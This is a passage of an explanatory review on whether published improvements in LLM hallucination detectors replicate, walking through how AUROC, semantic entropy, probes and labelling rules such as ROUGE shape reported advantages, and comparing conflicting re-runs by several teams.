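# Replicability of reported improvements in LLM error and hallucination detection

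## How a hallucination detector is scored and compared

A large language model (LLM) writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and it can write a false statement as fluently as a true one. Researchers call false or unsupported output hallucination. A hallucination detector scores how likely an LLM's answer is to be wrong or unsupported, so that a user can withhold doubtful answers or check them another way. The LLM whose answers the detector checks is called the answering model.

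Papers that introduce a detector usually report that it beats the alternatives they tested, and the margin is the detector's reported advantage. In a re-run, a different team tests the same detector, using the original code or its own. These teams do not always reproduce the reported advantage. Many of the reasons lie in how the margin is produced, which takes more steps than a single figure in a results table suggests.

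Hallucination detectors face different kinds of error. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) focus on confabulations, which they define as answers that are wrong and also arbitrary, so that a different random seed would have produced a different answer. For example, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib may name the right protein variant on one try and a wrong one on the next. A model that has learned a popular misconception instead repeats the same error every time. Their detector should catch only confabulations, but their test counts every wrong answer, so they regard their results as a lower bound.

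### From a question to a reported advantage

In one experiment, researchers asked six open models 400 test questions from each of five datasets (trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, Google searches and arithmetic word problems).

1. The prompt asks for one brief but complete sentence. It leaves out the background passages that some datasets supply, because with those passages the models made too few mistakes to study.
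2. The answering model writes one answer at temperature 0.1, a setting at which it mostly picks its likeliest words. This is the answer under test.
3. A labelling rule marks that answer right or wrong. In this case GPT-4 reads the question, the dataset's reference answer and the model's answer, and replies yes or no to whether the two answers mean the same.
4. The detector produces its score, without access to the reference answer.
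5. A statistic called AUROC turns all the scores and labels for one dataset and one model into a single number.
6. The authors repeat the last two steps for rival detectors and compare the averages over all 30 pairs of dataset and model.

Semantic entropy, the new detector, averaged 0.790. The best rival reached 0.698, so the reported advantage was 0.092.

Other teams choose differently at nearly every step. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that runs 16 detectors on shared answers and labels, uses GPT-4o-mini as the judge model (an LLM that decides whether an answer is correct). The judge labels each answer as correct, a hallucination or an abstention, and the benchmark then drops the abstentions. A reply of "I don't know" would therefore be excluded, whereas it should count as an error under the yes-or-no rule of Farquhar and colleagues. For *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul,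 Liusie and Gales, 2023), human annotators labelled 1,908 sentences from 238 encyclopedia-style passages written by GPT-3. When two annotators disagreed, the harsher label was used. Under that rule, 73 per cent of the sentences counted as containing something false.

A labelling rule that takes fewer resources counts the words that an answer shares with the reference, often using a measure called ROUGE. Flaws in ROUGE can change which detector scores best. Farquhar and colleagues used a similar overlap measure for very short answers but not for full sentences, because a long answer overlaps too little with a short reference even when it is correct.

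### AUROC by hand

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher detector score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector 1.0. To compute it, pair every wrong answer with every right one and count the pairs in which the wrong answer scores higher, with half a point for a tie. Here are six invented answers with the scores of a new detector and of a baseline:

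| Answer | Label | New detector | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | wrong | 0.9 | 2.1 |
| B | right | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| C | wrong | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| D | wrong | 0.3 | 1.4 |
| E | right | 0.2 | 1.3 |
| F | right | 0.1 | 1.1 |

Three wrong and three right answers make nine pairs of one wrong and one right answer. The new detector scores A above all three right answers, and scores C and D above E and F but not B. It therefore ranks seven of the nine pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 0.78. The baseline ranks six correctly, for an AUROC of 0.67, so the new detector's lead of 0.11 comes from a difference of one pair.

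Now suppose a different labelling rule accepts answer C as right. The scores stay the same, but this one changed label reverses the order of the detectors: the new detector falls to six of eight pairs (0.75) and the baseline rises to seven of eight (0.88). A single label has far less effect in real test sets because they are far larger, but a labelling rule that errs in a consistent direction changes many labels at once.

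Only the order of the scores matters, so the two columns can use different scales. But reversing the sign of the new detector in the table would change its score from 0.78 to 0.22, so researchers need to decide which end of the scale means "wrong" before they look at the test labels. Li and colleagues decide this using the test set itself, so no detector in their results falls below 0.5. A detector that truly ranked answers slightly the wrong way round, at 0.45, would appear at 0.55. This inflates the scores of weak detectors but doesn't affect strong ones.

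Another statistic besides AUROC is the area under the precision–recall curve, which Manakul and colleagues report for single sentences. On this measure, the score from random guessing depends on how common errors are. Guessing scores 73 out of 100 for finding false sentences in their data, so a simple probability baseline's score of 83 is a more modest result than an AUROC of 0.83 would be.

### What detectors need access to

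Some detectors need only the text of the answers. Others need the probabilities that the answering model assigned to its words, and still others need its hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer of the network computes for each token. Anyone can obtain the text, but companies that sell access to a model often withhold the probabilities and hidden states.

**Perplexity** is the usual cheap baseline. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability of the answer's tokens:

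$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_t\right)$$

An answer of four tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.9 has a perplexity of 1.33. If the third token's probability were 0.1, the perplexity would be 1.98. Manakul and colleagues use the average negative log-probability without the exponential, which ranks answers in the same order and so gives the same AUROC. The weakness of the measure is that it can also rise when a model spreads probability across different phrasings of the same fact.

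**Semantic entropy** is an attempt to remove that weakness. The detector samples several answers to the same question, ten in the version of Farquhar and colleagues, at a temperature high enough to let them vary. A second model then checks pairs of answers for entailment. Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other. With $p_c$ as the share of group $c$, the score is

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$$

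Suppose ten samples fall into groups of 7, 2 and 1 by meaning. With natural logarithms, the three terms are 0.25, 0.32 and 0.23, and the entropy is 0.80. It would be 0 if all ten samples had the same meaning and 2.30 if each had a different one. Every answer to the question gets the same score, so the answer under test gets 0.80 whether it agrees with the group of seven or the group of one.

The entropy depends heavily on how the replies are grouped. Farquhar and colleagues describe a case where their method wrongly flagged a correct answer about the launch of a television service because it separated replies that gave the full date from those that gave only the year. Splitting the group of seven above into four and three in the same way would raise the entropy from 0.80 to 1.28 without any change in the replies.

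The simple count is also only one way to estimate the shares. Farquhar and colleagues' main version weights each group by the probabilities of its sampled texts, averaged per token so that long answers do not dominate. In *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025) call the count the histogram estimator and the weighted version the rescaled estimator, which they test with and without the averaging. All three versions are called semantic entropy.

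**SelfCheckGPT** also compares samples, but it scores each sentence of the tested answer separately. In one version, a language-inference model estimates the probability that a sampled text contradicts the sentence, and the detector averages that probability over 20 samples. With three samples and contradiction probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, the sentence would score 0.6. Another version asks an LLM whether each sample supports the sentence and counts yes as 0, no as 1 and anything else as 0.5. Neither version needs probabilities from the answering model, so both work on a model that returns only text.

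*INSIDE* (2024) introduced **EigenScore**, which measures how much sampled answers differ in their hidden states, without comparing their texts. In Li and colleagues' version, each answer becomes one vector, the average of its tokens' hidden states. The detector computes the covariance matrix of these vectors, adds 0.001 to its diagonal and averages the base-10 logarithms of the singular values. A higher score means a wider spread. If all samples had identical hidden states, the covariance would be zero and the score −3. With two dimensions and variances of 1 and 0.1, the score would be about −0.5. *INSIDE* also cuts off extreme values to catch errors that a model confidently repeats across samples.

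A **supervised probe** is a small classifier that learns from labelled examples and takes the answering model's hidden states as input. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell built the best-known one, SAPLMA, in 2023. According to *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025), they fed true and false statements to two models, recorded the activations at one of five layers, and trained a network with three hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units to tell true from false. They trained on five topics and tested on a sixth. A probe takes almost no compute to run, but it needs labelled data and may learn features of that data that are unrelated to error.

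Some probes are trained **without human labels**. MIND, from *Unsupervised Real-Time Hallucination Detection based on the Internal States* (2024), trains a small network on the hidden states of generated text. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, use semantic entropy as the training signal. They compute it from ten samples for each training question, divide the results into high and low, and train a logistic regression to predict the category from the hidden state of a single answer. Training requires no correctness labels, and the trained probe needs no further samples.

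**Judge models** can also serve as detectors. In the P(True) method, the prompt gives the answering model several of its own sampled answers, followed by the answer under test, and the score comes from the probability the model assigns to the option "True". Simpler versions prompt for a grade or for a confidence between 0 and 1. A judge used as a detector must work without the reference answer, which the judge that supplies the labels has in its prompt. If one LLM fills both roles in the same experiment, any biases shared by the two roles will tend to raise the detector's measured performance.

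These methods differ greatly in running time. On a small Llama model, Li and colleagues found that perplexity took 4.5 seconds for 100 answers, while semantic entropy took 444 seconds, most of it spent generating five extra answers to each question.

### Three questions about replication

Saying that a detector's result replicates can mean that the same code gives the same number, that a new implementation gives the same result, or that the result holds under new conditions. A result that replicates in one of these senses may not replicate in the others.

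Rerunning a paper's code should reproduce its reported score, but this takes careful record-keeping. A detector that samples at temperature 1 receives different samples on every run unless the researchers fix the random seed or store the texts, and a judge model behind a commercial interface can change or disappear. Li and colleagues store the answers and samples and have every detector read the same files. Getting the same score again shows that the paper agrees with its code, but it doesn't show that the labels or the code are correct, because a rerun repeats any mistakes in them.

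In a *new implementation*, a second team writes the detector from its published description, which leaves some choices open. For example, *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) describes SAPLMA as a probe on activations averaged over all tokens, and spells out the acronym differently from other papers. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) uses only the final token, tries up to six layers and reports the best. *Calibrating LLM Confidence by Probing Perturbed Representation Stability* (2025) runs three versions, on the final, middle and upper-middle layers. Li and colleagues use the final layer by default, with two hidden layers in the probe instead of three. Each choice is defensible, but a result listed as "SAPLMA" in a table could come from any of these versions.

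Printed formulas can also contain errors. For the count version of semantic entropy, Kossen and colleagues divide the size of each group by the number of groups, but they clearly mean the number of samples. Code that followed the formula exactly would give the groups of 7, 2 and 1 samples "probabilities" of 2.33, 0.67 and 0.33.

Sometimes a reimplementation changes a central part of the method. Li and colleagues train their versions of MIND and of the semantic entropy probe on correctness labels, which both original methods were designed to avoid. They explain that MIND's original way of making training labels is tied to its source setting. Their overview of methods nonetheless lists MIND as unsupervised and the entropy probe as supervised by semantic entropy. The change to the entropy probe matters more, because Kossen and colleagues proposed it as an improvement on probes trained on correctness.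 They found that the two kinds of probe performed about equally on familiar tasks, but that theirs scored 2 to 10 AUROC points higher (on a scale of 100) on unfamiliar ones. A score for the "semantic entropy probe" in *OpenHalDet*, whether high or low, is therefore weak evidence about the detector that Kossen and colleagues proposed. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their implementations may not match every original configuration.

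The third question is whether a result holds when the detector stays the same but the answering model, prompt, subject matter or labels change. Belikova and Rykov (2026) argue in *Mycelium* that a score always describes a detector and a benchmark together. They consider two scores directly comparable only if the benchmarks are similar enough in what they count as a hallucination, the unit they judge (a whole response, a claim or a span of words), their labels, their metric and their kinds of examples. A detector that does worse on harder material has not failed to replicate in the same sense as one whose formula was miscopied, but the difference may not matter much to a user who needs it for that material.

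In practice the last two questions often arise together. EigenScore was first tested on OPT and first-generation LLaMA models. When Li and colleagues ran it on Llama 3 and Qwen3, they changed the implementation, the answering models, the prompts and the labelling rule at the same time. A low score in such a re-run has several possible causes, and only a test that changes one thing at a time can separate them.

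### Why a rank can change when the number does not

To say that a detector scores 0.78 is a claim about one method. To say that it is the best is a claim about every method in the comparison, and it can fail because one of the others moved. The question-answering results of Li and colleagues contain a clear case. The table gives AUROC on a scale of 100 for their label-trained version of MIND and for four competitors, with MIND's rank among all 17 entries:

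| Answering model | MIND | SAPLMA | Entropy probe | PRISM | Self-evaluation | MIND's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77.5 | 81.0 | 81.0 | 82.0 | 71.6 | 4th |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.4 | 76.0 | 65.8 | 74.1 | 68.5 | 1st |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.4 | 80.9 | 64.8 | 73.7 | 76.9 | 3rd |
| Qwen3-14B | 78.3 | 74.0 | 72.9 | 71.0 | 73.9 | 1st |

PRISM is another supervised probe, and in self-evaluation the answering model grades its own answer. MIND's score stays within three points throughout. From Llama-3.1-8B to Llama-3.2-3B, it gains less than one point but rises from fourth place to first, because the three probes above it lose between 5 and 15 points. A paper that tested only Llama-3.2-3B could have reported MIND as a new best detector, even though MIND scores almost the same on Llama-3.1-8B, where it ranks fourth.

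Sometimes a detector's published score does not replicate, but its advantage over the baselines does. For example, a stricter labelling rule or a harder dataset can lower every detector's score by a similar amount without changing their ranking. A re-run that reports only the new detector's score does not show whether the advantage held, so it has to include the baselines too, on the same answers and labels.

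Competing detectors may also narrow the gap as the answering models change. Farquhar and colleagues found that semantic entropy's score stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes, while P(True) seemed to improve as the models grew. They thought P(True) might become more competitive when used on very capable models.

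## What happened when other teams re-ran published detectors

Most published detectors performed worse than perplexity when Li and colleagues ran them through a single pipeline. Their benchmark compares perplexity with 16 other entries on question answering across four main answering models, for a total of 64 comparisons. The other entry had the higher average AUROC in only 16 of these, and three probes account for 12 of those 16.

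All detectors share the same answers and labels, so different questions or a different judge can't explain a gap between two of them. Eight of the 17 datasets cover question answering, from multiple choice to conversation, and the others cover retrieved documents, summaries, mathematics, science, code, tool use and multilingual reading. Li and colleagues used 60 per cent of each dataset for training, 20 for validation and 20 for testing.

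The entries include several less familiar methods. HaloScope guesses labels for unlabelled answers from the position of their hidden states. CCS looks for a direction in the hidden states that gives consistent verdicts on contrasting versions of the same item. The ICR Probe tracks how hidden states change from layer to layer. Length-normalised entropy and SAR compute uncertainty from the probabilities of sampled answers, while lexical similarity measures how many words the samples share. Verbalised confidence is the confidence level the model gives in its output.

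| Entries | Use of correctness labels | Comparisons | Wins over perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA, MIND, PRISM | train on them | 12 | 12 |
| Semantic entropy probe | trains on them | 4 | 2 |
| ICR Probe | trains on them | 4 | 0 |
| HaloScope, CCS | choose settings or direction with them | 8 | 0 |
| Self-evaluation | none | 4 | 2 |
| Semantic entropy, EigenScore, SelfCheckGPT (two versions), lexical similarity, length-normalised entropy, SAR, verbalised confidence | none | 32 | 0 |

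The winning probes, SAPLMA, MIND and PRISM, had a large advantage over perplexity, which uses no labels. They were trained on labelled answers to the same dataset, written by the same model and marked by the same judge. To use them on a new subject, someone would first have to label some answers, possibly many. Li and colleagues' timing test used at most 100 examples from each of four datasets, with Llama-3.2-3B as the answering model. SAPLMA averaged 0.58 in that test and perplexity 0.77. On the full versions of the same datasets the order reverses, with 0.72 for SAPLMA and 0.67 for perplexity. The small test's figures are rough because it leaves only about 20 answers per dataset for scoring, but a probe with thousands of inputs could easily do that badly when trained on 60 examples. Labels alone are not enough, since the ICR Probe also had them and never beat perplexity.

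The pattern also appears with a much larger answering model. Li and colleagues had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model answer questions from five of the question-answering datasets. Across those five, the four stronger probes average 0.78 to 0.82, while perplexity and self-evaluation both average 0.75. Everything else scores lower.

The choice of tasks affects the count more. When scores are averaged over all 17 datasets, the other entry beats perplexity in 22 of the 64 comparisons instead of 16. Nine of those 22 are on Llama-3.2-3B, where 15 of the 16 other entries beat perplexity on code. Semantic entropy, EigenScore, HaloScope, CCS, the ICR Probe and verbalised confidence score below perplexity on all four models in both counts.

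A tally also doesn't show how large each loss was. One version of SelfCheckGPT lost to perplexity on Llama-3.2-3B by 0.0004, which is effectively a tie. Semantic entropy lost on Llama-3.1-8B by 0.135.

Re-runs need checking too, because some of the detailed scores here look wrong. On Qwen3-8B, length-normalised entropy matches perplexity to the last printed digit on 13 of the 17 datasets. Li and colleagues describe a fallback that would explain this. When the probabilities of the samples are missing, their code uses the average negative log-probability of the single answer, which ranks answers exactly as perplexity does. Most of the matching scores are therefore probably just perplexity. HaloScope also has identical scores for the two smaller Llama models on nine datasets, although each model generated its own answers. No fallback they describe would explain this, and a copying error seems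 more likely than coincidence. These problems affect at most three of the 64 comparisons.

### A harsher verdict from a second re-run

In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) conclude that most established detectors perform near chance when the test data are sound. They ran 22 methods, including eight of their own, on Llama-3.3-70B, and four of the 22 on 11 other models. They disregard most of their test sets because the prompts in those sets contain the text of the answers. They describe the two remaining sets, HaluBench and RAGTruth, as freely generated. HaluBench contains questions from several domains, with pass or fail labels from an automated judge. In RAGTruth, human experts marked errors in responses based on retrieved documents.

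On HaluBench, SAPLMA scored 0.91. HaMI, a probe that learns from several sampled answers, scored 0.87 and PRISM 0.80. MIND, HaloScope and the semantic entropy probe all scored 0.67, SelfCheckGPT 0.54 and EigenScore 0.50. SAPLMA did well on all twelve models, scoring between 0.79 and 0.94 with a mean of 0.88, while SelfCheckGPT averaged 0.56. On RAGTruth, almost every detector did about as well as guessing, including SAPLMA at 0.46.

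A similar count is possible with these results, using average log-probability in place of perplexity. Average log-probability scored 0.56 on HaluBench and 0.52 on RAGTruth. Nine of the 12 other published methods beat it on HaluBench, but only three did on RAGTruth, by 0.03 at most. So the published methods do much better against the simple baseline on HaluBench than they did in Li and colleagues' results, partly because the baseline is so weak on HaluBench.

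Hussain and Kantarcioglu's written conclusions are more negative than their scores. They write that MIND, HaloScope, the semantic entropy probe and two other detectors score between 0.49 and 0.62 on HaluBench, and call this near chance. Their results table lists three of the five at 0.67, which is weak but well above guessing. A fourth, HalluShift, is listed at 0.31 and would score 0.69 with its sign reversed. They also write that every method scores between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, but the table lists PRISM at 0.39 and one of their own methods, which measures how much activations vary between samples, at 0.78. If the 0.78 is correct, it contradicts their description of RAGTruth as unsolved.

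Other figures also conflict. DRIFT, the main detector that Hussain and Kantarcioglu propose, scores 0.55 on a medical dataset in one table and 0.89 in another. They report both 0.54 and 0.97 for another of their methods on HaluEval, a set of question-and-answer pairs. These discrepancies are several times larger than most reported improvements, and readers cannot tell from the paper which figures are right.

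It is also doubtful that the tested models wrote the HaluBench answers. The set has 250 passes and 250 failures, with the same labels for all twelve models. A text-only control, which compares the wording of a hallucinated answer with that of a reference answer, scores 0.77 on HaluBench but about 0.50 on freely generated data, according to a diagram in the paper. The highest HaluBench score, 0.97, belongs to a method that the authors say requires answer text in the prompt. This suggests that the answers came with the dataset. If so, SAPLMA's score of 0.91 shows that a probe can separate good answers from bad ones when a model reads them, but not that it can catch the model's own mistakes.

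The detectors that rely on sampling may not have had a fair test. Hussain and Kantarcioglu write that all generation used temperature 0, at which a model picks its most likely word every time, so ten samples would be ten copies of the same answer. EigenScore measures the spread between samples, so it would then give every question the same score and have an AUROC of exactly 0.50. It scored exactly that on four of the six test sets. It scored 0.55 and 0.59 on the other two, so some questions must have had differing samples. Still, its low scores are weak evidence against it until someone checks the stored samples.

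### Published detectors in new settings

Two more re-runs cover some of the same detectors. *The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) tested six methods on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, using three question-answering datasets and GPT-4o-mini as the judge. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (Lee, Seo and Lim, 2026) used existing pairs of factual and hallucinated answers. Three models of about 7 billion parameters processed these answers rather than generating their own.

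The table shows the models and data used in the original papers, as Li and colleagues list them, and the AUROC from each re-run. Ranges cover the different answering models. For Hussain and Kantarcioglu, the first figure is for HaluBench and the second is for RAGTruth.

| Detector | Originally tested on | Li and colleagues, question answering | Hussain and Kantarcioglu | Lee and colleagues | Janiak and colleagues |
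|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA | OPT, Llama 2; true and false statements | 0.74–0.81 | 0.91 / 0.46 | 0.92 | – |
| MIND | Falcon, GPT-J, OPT, Llama 2; HELM benchmark | 0.75–0.78 | 0.67 / 0.51 | – | – |
| HaloScope | OPT, Llama 2; four question-answering sets | 0.57–0.61 | 0.67 / 0.51 | 0.61 | – |
| EigenScore | OPT, first LLaMA; three question-answering sets | 0.59–0.64 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.66–0.69 |
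| ICR Probe | Qwen2.5, Llama 3; four question-answering sets | 0.58–0.61 | – | 0.58 | – |
| Semantic entropy | LLaMA, Falcon, Mistral; five question-answering sets | 0.59–0.66 | – | – | 0.71–0.76 |

Farquhar and colleagues originally reported an average score of 0.790 for semantic entropy. When other teams re-ran it, Janiak and colleagues got slightly lower scores, 0.76 and 0.71, and Li and colleagues got much lower ones. These differences show only roughly how much performance fell, because the models, questions and labels also changed.

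SAPLMA, from 2023, holds up better than the newer methods in the table except on RAGTruth. HaloScope has the most consistently poor results. Lee and colleagues used its official code, while the other two teams wrote quite different versions. Hussain and Kantarcioglu's version scores how badly a compressed representation reconstructs the hidden states, and Li and colleagues' version trains a classifier on guessed labels. One faulty implementation would not explain low scores in all three studies. A change of answering model still might, because none of the teams used the Llama 2 and OPT models tested in the HaloScope paper.

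Lee and colleagues write that HaloScope, the ICR Probe and two other methods were built for answers that a model generates, so the paired-answer test is "outside their native deployment regime" and does not call the published numbers into question. Their small pilot with 817 answers shows how much the setting can matter. They took the direction in hidden states that best separated the averages of true and false answers in their pairs, and used it to score answers that the model had generated itself. The AUROC was 0.477, slightly worse than guessing, although a probe trained and tested on the pairs reached 0.943.

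Differences in setting are a less convincing explanation for the ICR Probe's low scores. Li and colleagues tested it on generated answers with a Llama 3.1 model, using versions of all four datasets from its original evaluation. It scored between 0.54 and 0.65, even though it was trained on labels from each dataset. Because the setting was close to the original, either the reported advantage is fragile or the new implementation has a fault. Running the original code on one of the original models would be the obvious test.

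All but one of the teams that re-ran published detectors had an interest in the outcome because they were also proposing their own methods. Hussain and Kantarcioglu introduce DRIFT, Lee and colleagues introduce a probe called LayerMix, and Janiak and colleagues adapt a measure called effective rank as a new indicator of hallucination. Only Li and colleagues had no new detector. The comparisons showed little advantage for the new methods, which makes the results more believable. DRIFT and SAPLMA have the same mean of 0.879 on HaluBench, and LayerMix leads an ordinary linear probe on the best single layer by 0.002.

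Janiak and colleagues cite an older comparison, the 2023 LM-Polygraph benchmark of uncertainty methods, to support the view that simple baselines remain surprisingly competitive.

### Why the re-runs contradict each other

A reader could cite one re-run to show that a detector works and another to show that it doesn't, though some of these contradictions disappear on closer inspection.

MIND beats perplexity on all four models in Li and colleagues' question-answering results, but Hussain and Kantarcioglu count it among the failures. The two teams tested different detectors with similar networks. Li and colleagues trained theirs on correctness labels, while Hussain and Kantarcioglu derived labels from the model's entropy. The entropy-based version is closer to the original approach, and Li and colleagues' strong scores mostly confirm that supervised probes work. However, it isn't entirely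 clear what Hussain and Kantarcioglu ran, because they describe MIND as their own reimplementation in one place and refer to a re-run with "corrected official code" in another.

The teams may have meant different methods by PRISM. Li and colleagues cite a 2025 paper on internal states guided by prompts, while Hussain and Kantarcioglu cite a 2024 paper with a different title and different authors. Hussain and Kantarcioglu also describe PRISM in two ways, once as combining signals through cross-attention, which lets one part of a network draw on another, and once as reading a single representation after a prompt about truth. PRISM's 0.39 on RAGTruth is hard to interpret without knowing which of these they built.

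#### SAPLMA on RAGTruth

Hussain and Kantarcioglu reported a score of 0.46 for SAPLMA on RAGTruth, while Li and colleagues reported scores between 0.70 and 0.78. Their implementations differ in several ways that might explain the gap, but the teams' other results make most of these explanations unlikely.

- **Compressed weights.** Hussain and Kantarcioglu stored the model's weights in 4 bits to fit it into memory, which distorts hidden states slightly. On one other model this produced invalid numbers, and they had to repeat the extraction with 8 bits. But SAPLMA reached 0.91 on HaluBench with the same 4-bit model.
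- **Pooling of activations.** Their SAPLMA reads the hidden state of the last token only, and could miss an error in the middle of a long response. Li and colleagues average over all tokens by default. But DRIFT also averages over the response, and it scored 0.47.
- **Type of classifier.** Hussain and Kantarcioglu use a linear probe in place of SAPLMA's small neural network. That version did very well on HaluBench too, so linearity alone is not a handicap.

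The remaining possible explanation is a difference in the data. Li and colleagues had each answering model write new responses to the RAGTruth prompts and used GPT-4o-mini to label them. Hussain and Kantarcioglu used the human labels for the responses stored in the dataset, so Llama-3.3-70B was apparently processing text that other models had written. Its hidden states would then reflect how it processes finished text, and might not reflect the uncertainty of the model that wrote it.

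The baseline also scored lower, which supports this explanation. Perplexity scored between 0.62 and 0.74 on RAGTruth in Li and colleagues' results, and average log-probability scored 0.52 in Hussain and Kantarcioglu's. This calculation requires no training or choice of layers, so whatever changed between the two tests seems to have affected more than SAPLMA. The cause could still be the labels or the mix of task types in RAGTruth rather than which models wrote the answers. Separating these possibilities would require scoring the stored responses with the models that wrote them.

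#### Semantic entropy against perplexity

Semantic entropy loses to perplexity on all four models in Li and colleagues' question-answering averages. In Janiak and colleagues' results it wins in all six combinations of model and dataset, by between 0.018 and 0.201, when a judge model supplies the labels. Both teams used GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and both tested Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. This allows an unusually close comparison:

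| Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA | Janiak and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.832 | 0.709 |
| Perplexity | 0.789 | 0.910 |
| EigenScore | 0.734 | 0.730 |

EigenScore's results are almost identical in the two re-runs. Semantic entropy scores 0.12 lower in the second re-run and perplexity scores 0.12 higher, so semantic entropy goes from leading perplexity by 0.04 to trailing it by 0.20. A difference in how semantic entropy was implemented could explain only about half of this change.

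There are at least three possible reasons for that half. Li and colleagues drew five samples per question, while Janiak and colleagues drew ten. Five samples can form groups in only seven combinations of sizes, compared with 42 for ten, so a score based on five is coarser and produces more ties. Li and colleagues also changed the entailment model that decides which answers share a meaning, because the usual one did not run in their software environment. The whole score depends on how the answers are grouped, which they say is the only thing this change affects.

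The third possible reason is how the samples were weighted. Farquhar and colleagues' main version averages each sample's log-probability over its tokens. Li and colleagues describe converting the whole sequence's log-likelihood into weights and do not mention dividing by length. Dividing by length can greatly change the entropy for long answers. Suppose two samples of 100 tokens disagree and have total log-probabilities of −60 and −70. Without division by length, the first gets a weight of 0.99995 and the entropy is about 0.0005, as if the samples agreed. With division, the weights are 0.52 and 0.48 and the entropy is 0.69, close to the maximum for two groups.

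Results on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic problems with long worked solutions, fit this suspicion. Semantic entropy scored between 0.50 and 0.55 on it for all four models. SAR scored between 0.67 and 0.75 using the same five samples, so the samples evidently contained useful information that semantic entropy did not capture. The weights may be the cause, or the entailment model may have put nearly every long solution in its own group. The weights should have a smaller effect on short trivia answers.

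The other half of the reversal, which concerns perplexity, is most likely due to the prompt. Janiak and colleagues asked for concise answers, while Li and colleagues' general template for questions does not. Perplexity depends on how a model phrases its answer as well as on what it knows, so a change in format can make it a better or worse detector. In Janiak and colleagues' own experiment, adding five worked examples to the prompt raised perplexity's score on Llama from 0.725 to 0.784, slightly ahead of semantic entropy at 0.773. On Mistral, semantic entropy stayed ahead by 0.087. Another difference between the studies is that Janiak and colleagues count refusals as errors, while Li and colleagues leave them out.

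Semantic entropy's advantage over perplexity therefore replicates under conditions close to the original, with ten samples and short answers. Li and colleagues' results are good evidence that the advantage doesn't hold under every reasonable change of prompt and implementation, but weaker evidence about the method as published.

### A partial success: hallucination neurons

A re-run can also confirm only part of a claim. *H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that fewer than 0.1 per cent of the neurons in an LLM can reliably predict when it will hallucinate, and that changing these neurons changes the model's behaviour. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a general and a medical version of Google's 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3.

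They asked each model up to 2,000 questions from each of three datasets and sampled ten answers per question. They kept a question only if all ten answers were right or all ten were wrong. They then trained a linear classifier on the activations from the remaining questions, using a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. The classifier used between two and nine of the 348,160 neurons.

That was enough to detect errors, with AUROCs of 0.81 on trivia, 0.97 on biomedical questions and 0.63 on Google searches for the general model, and 0.74, 0.96 and 0.61 for the medical one. The finding held up when another team tested it, but the test made the task easier by leaving out questions that a model gets right only some of the time, which users also face.

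Cavus and colleagues say that they exceeded the original results, but they compare different quantities. They calculate their own gaps as AUROC minus 0.5, which gives 0.31 for the general model on trivia. The original gaps, as they quote them, are differences in accuracy of about 0.15, 0.15 and 0.11. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on right and on wrong answers, is closer to the original measure. On balanced accuracy, the general model beats guessing by 0.21, 0.42 and 0.13. The medical model beats it by 0.16 and 0.39 on the first two datasets, but by only 0.03 on Google searches. Detection replicated in most of the six cases, but showing that it improved on the original would require a common measure.

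The causal effect is small. When Cavus and colleagues switched off the selected neurons in the general model, its accuracy on trivia fell from 49.6 to 47.2 per cent. Switching off random neurons from the same layers lowered it to 48.2 per cent, so more than half of the drop may be unrelated to hallucination. They tested whether the selected neurons' effect differed significantly from no intervention, but not whether it differed from the effect of random neurons.

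The results did not support the idea that these particular neurons are special. Across the three datasets, 19 of the 22 neurons selected in the general model correlated strongly with others that the classifier had left out. A classifier trained with a different penalty, which spreads weight over correlated neurons, ranked at most a quarter of the same neurons at the top. No neuron was selected for all three datasets. The classifier seems to pick a few neurons from large groups that carry much the same information, and a slightly different training set leads it to pick others.

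Lee and colleagues found something similar in their own test with paired answers. The sets of the 20 most useful neurons from different portions of the data shared only four neurons, and a probe limited to 100 randomly chosen neurons still reached an AUROC of 0.84.

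## How the rule for marking answers wrong changes which detector wins

A labelling rule that shares a bias with one of the detectors can determine which detector wins. The best-documented case is a bias related to answer length.

### A correct answer that ROUGE rejects

Janiak and colleagues give an example of ROUGE's most common error. A model asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written replied, "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813." The reference answer is "1813".

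ROUGE-L, the usual version, finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, which here is one word. Precision is the sequence's share of the answer's words, 1/12 or 0.08, and recall is its share of the reference's words, 1/1. Their harmonic mean, the F1 score, is 0.15. This is below the common threshold of 0.3 that Janiak and colleagues use, so this correct answer counts as a hallucination.

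With a one-word reference, an answer of $n$ words that contains it gets a ROUGE score of $2/(n+1)$, so no answer longer than five words can pass. ROUGE can also pass a wrong answer, such as "23 episodes", which scores 0.5 against the reference "24 episodes".

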